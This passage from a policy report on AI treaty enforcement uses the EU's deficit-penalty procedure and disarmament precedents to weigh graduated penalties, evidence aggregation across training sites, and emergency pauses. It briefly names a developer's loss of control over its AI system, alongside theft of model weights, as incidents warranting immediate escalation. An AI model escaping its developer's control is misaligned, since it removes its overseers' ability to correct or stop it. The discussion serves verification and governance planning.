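For countries that use the euro, Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011, from the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2011), added three financial steps:

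| Step | When it applies | What the country gets back after correcting the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-bearing deposit | The country ignores a warning about its medium-term budget plans | The deposit and the interest |
| Interest-free deposit | The deficit is excessive, and the country has already lodged a deposit or seriously broken the rules | The deposit only |
| Fine | The country takes no effective action to correct the deficit | Nothing |

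Each step involves the same amount, 0.2% of GDP, so the steps become more severe only because the country gets less back. An AI treaty could copy this approach by holding money in a deposit until the final check.

The automatic part begins after a political decision by the Council that a country has failed to act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then has 20 days to recommend the penalty, which stands unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. The country also has ten days to ask for a reduction or cancellation, and must give reasons.

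The data behind a finding can be wrong. In July 2010 the Council opened a procedure against Finland, whose government had planned for a deficit of 4.1%. The actual figure was 2.5%, mainly because the economy grew faster than expected, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 12 July 2011 abrogating Decision 2010/408/EU* (2011), which closed the case. Finland had not exceeded the limit that year, but the decision described the excessive deficit as "corrected". No penalty had followed, so the mistake did Finland little harm. Bulgaria's deficit for 2009 was revised up from 3.9% to 4.3%, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 22 June 2012 abrogating Decision 2010/422/EU* (2012), but this didn't affect the finding.

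The procedure's main test came on 12 July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. This legally obliged the Commission to propose fines, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). Portugal's would have been about €359 million. Portugal asked for a fine of zero, citing its earlier spending cuts and reforms and the uncertainty after Britain's vote to leave the EU. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) found no exceptional economic circumstances but cancelled the fine because of Portugal's past efforts and new promises. The Council cancelled Spain's fine at the same time, on the Commission's recommendation.

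A tool for reversing penalties let two countries escape a penalty for a violation that the Council had confirmed. Nobody withdrew the finding, so this did not correct a false positive. The voting rule could not prevent the waiver, because it protects whatever the Commission recommends, including a fine of zero. Both countries later brought their deficits below 3% of GDP, so leniency may have done no harm, although economic growth helped them do so.

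Governments did accept a smaller penalty for a narrower offence. The same regulation allows fines for misreporting deficit data, and Parltrack records a Commission investigation of Spain. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts. This fine could take effect only if the Council voted for it.

In November 2026 the Commission recommended fining Bulgaria, as The Sofia Globe's *Dombrovskis* (2026) reports. The fine would be 0.02% of GDP, about €25 million, according to Sega's *ЕК иска България да бъде глобена заради бюджетния свръхдефицит* (2026). The evidence again involves disputed measurements and forecasts. Bulgaria had reported a 2025 deficit of 3.1%, while the EU's statistics office put it at 3.5%. An exemption for defence spending covered that excess, so the procedure rested on a projected 2026 deficit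 of 4.1%, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026).

ACTMedia's *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026) reports that the Commission suspended the excessive deficit procedure for eight of the ten countries under it, including France and Italy. The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026) reports that Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposed fine unfair because other countries were also failing to reduce their deficits. A treaty that penalised one AI company's country while excusing others would face the same complaint, so the secretariat should publish the standard it applied to each country.

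### Small violations, fast breakthroughs and unused steps

One objection to graduated responses is that a state could keep each violation too small to trigger a serious response. Suppose it splits a secret run among six sites, and the evidence at each is three times as likely from a violator as from a compliant operator. If the probability of a violation starts at 0.1%, the evidence from one site raises it only to 0.3%, too low for an inspection. The evidence from all six sites together raises it to 42%.

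A secretariat should therefore add up evidence across sites and over time instead of closing each case separately. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado similarly find that rules based on single incidents of AI accidents or misuse can miss harms that emerge only from a pattern, and they suggest rules for grouping related incidents. The treaty would have to define the groups in advance, perhaps by owner, to avoid the chance patterns described earlier. A software update common to all six sites could also produce the same weak signal at each one, and adding up those signals would make the error worse.

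Another objection is that a breakthrough could happen before the verifier has finished its steps. Gomez and Machado would escalate a few kinds of incident immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. An AI treaty could likewise impose a pause immediately, but only for rare and strong signals. If every alarm from the weekly test stopped ten thousand chips for ten days, the 103 false alarms a year would cost about $490 million in rent, compared with $15 million under the scheme above.

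Scher and colleagues want rulings on ambiguous situations within hours or days. Their proposed treaty would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, because a small body can act quickly. But two members can't rule quickly on a dispute between themselves, so a short automatic pause that expires unless inspectors support it seems more dependable. Neither approach would help if a breakthrough took only days in an undetected cluster.

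The EU's experience supports the remaining objection, that officials may never use the severe steps. Dorn and Scott found that very few disarmament treaties specify penalties at all. The organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention may set a deadline for fixing a problem, suspend a state's rights, recommend sanctions or refer the case to the UN, but it does not have to do any of these. Even a mild step can backfire. In June 1994 the IAEA suspended its non-medical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea left the agency within days. Later that year the United States offered North Korea two power reactors and fuel oil in return for freezing its nuclear programme.

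Frequent use of the early steps might help, since officials who handle 31 visits a year will have tested the procedure before the first suspension. Under the scheme, nobody can reduce a confirmed suspension to zero without new evidence, whereas the Commission could in 2016. But a great power could still ignore the rule or leave the treaty.

A smaller penalty may deter more than a larger one if officials are more willing to let it take effect. A suspension that does 50 units of harm to a violator but takes effect in only 10% of confirmed cases has an expected harm of 5 units. One that does 10 units and takes effect in 80% of cases has an expected harm of 8, and it does a fifth as much harm when imposed on a wrong finding.
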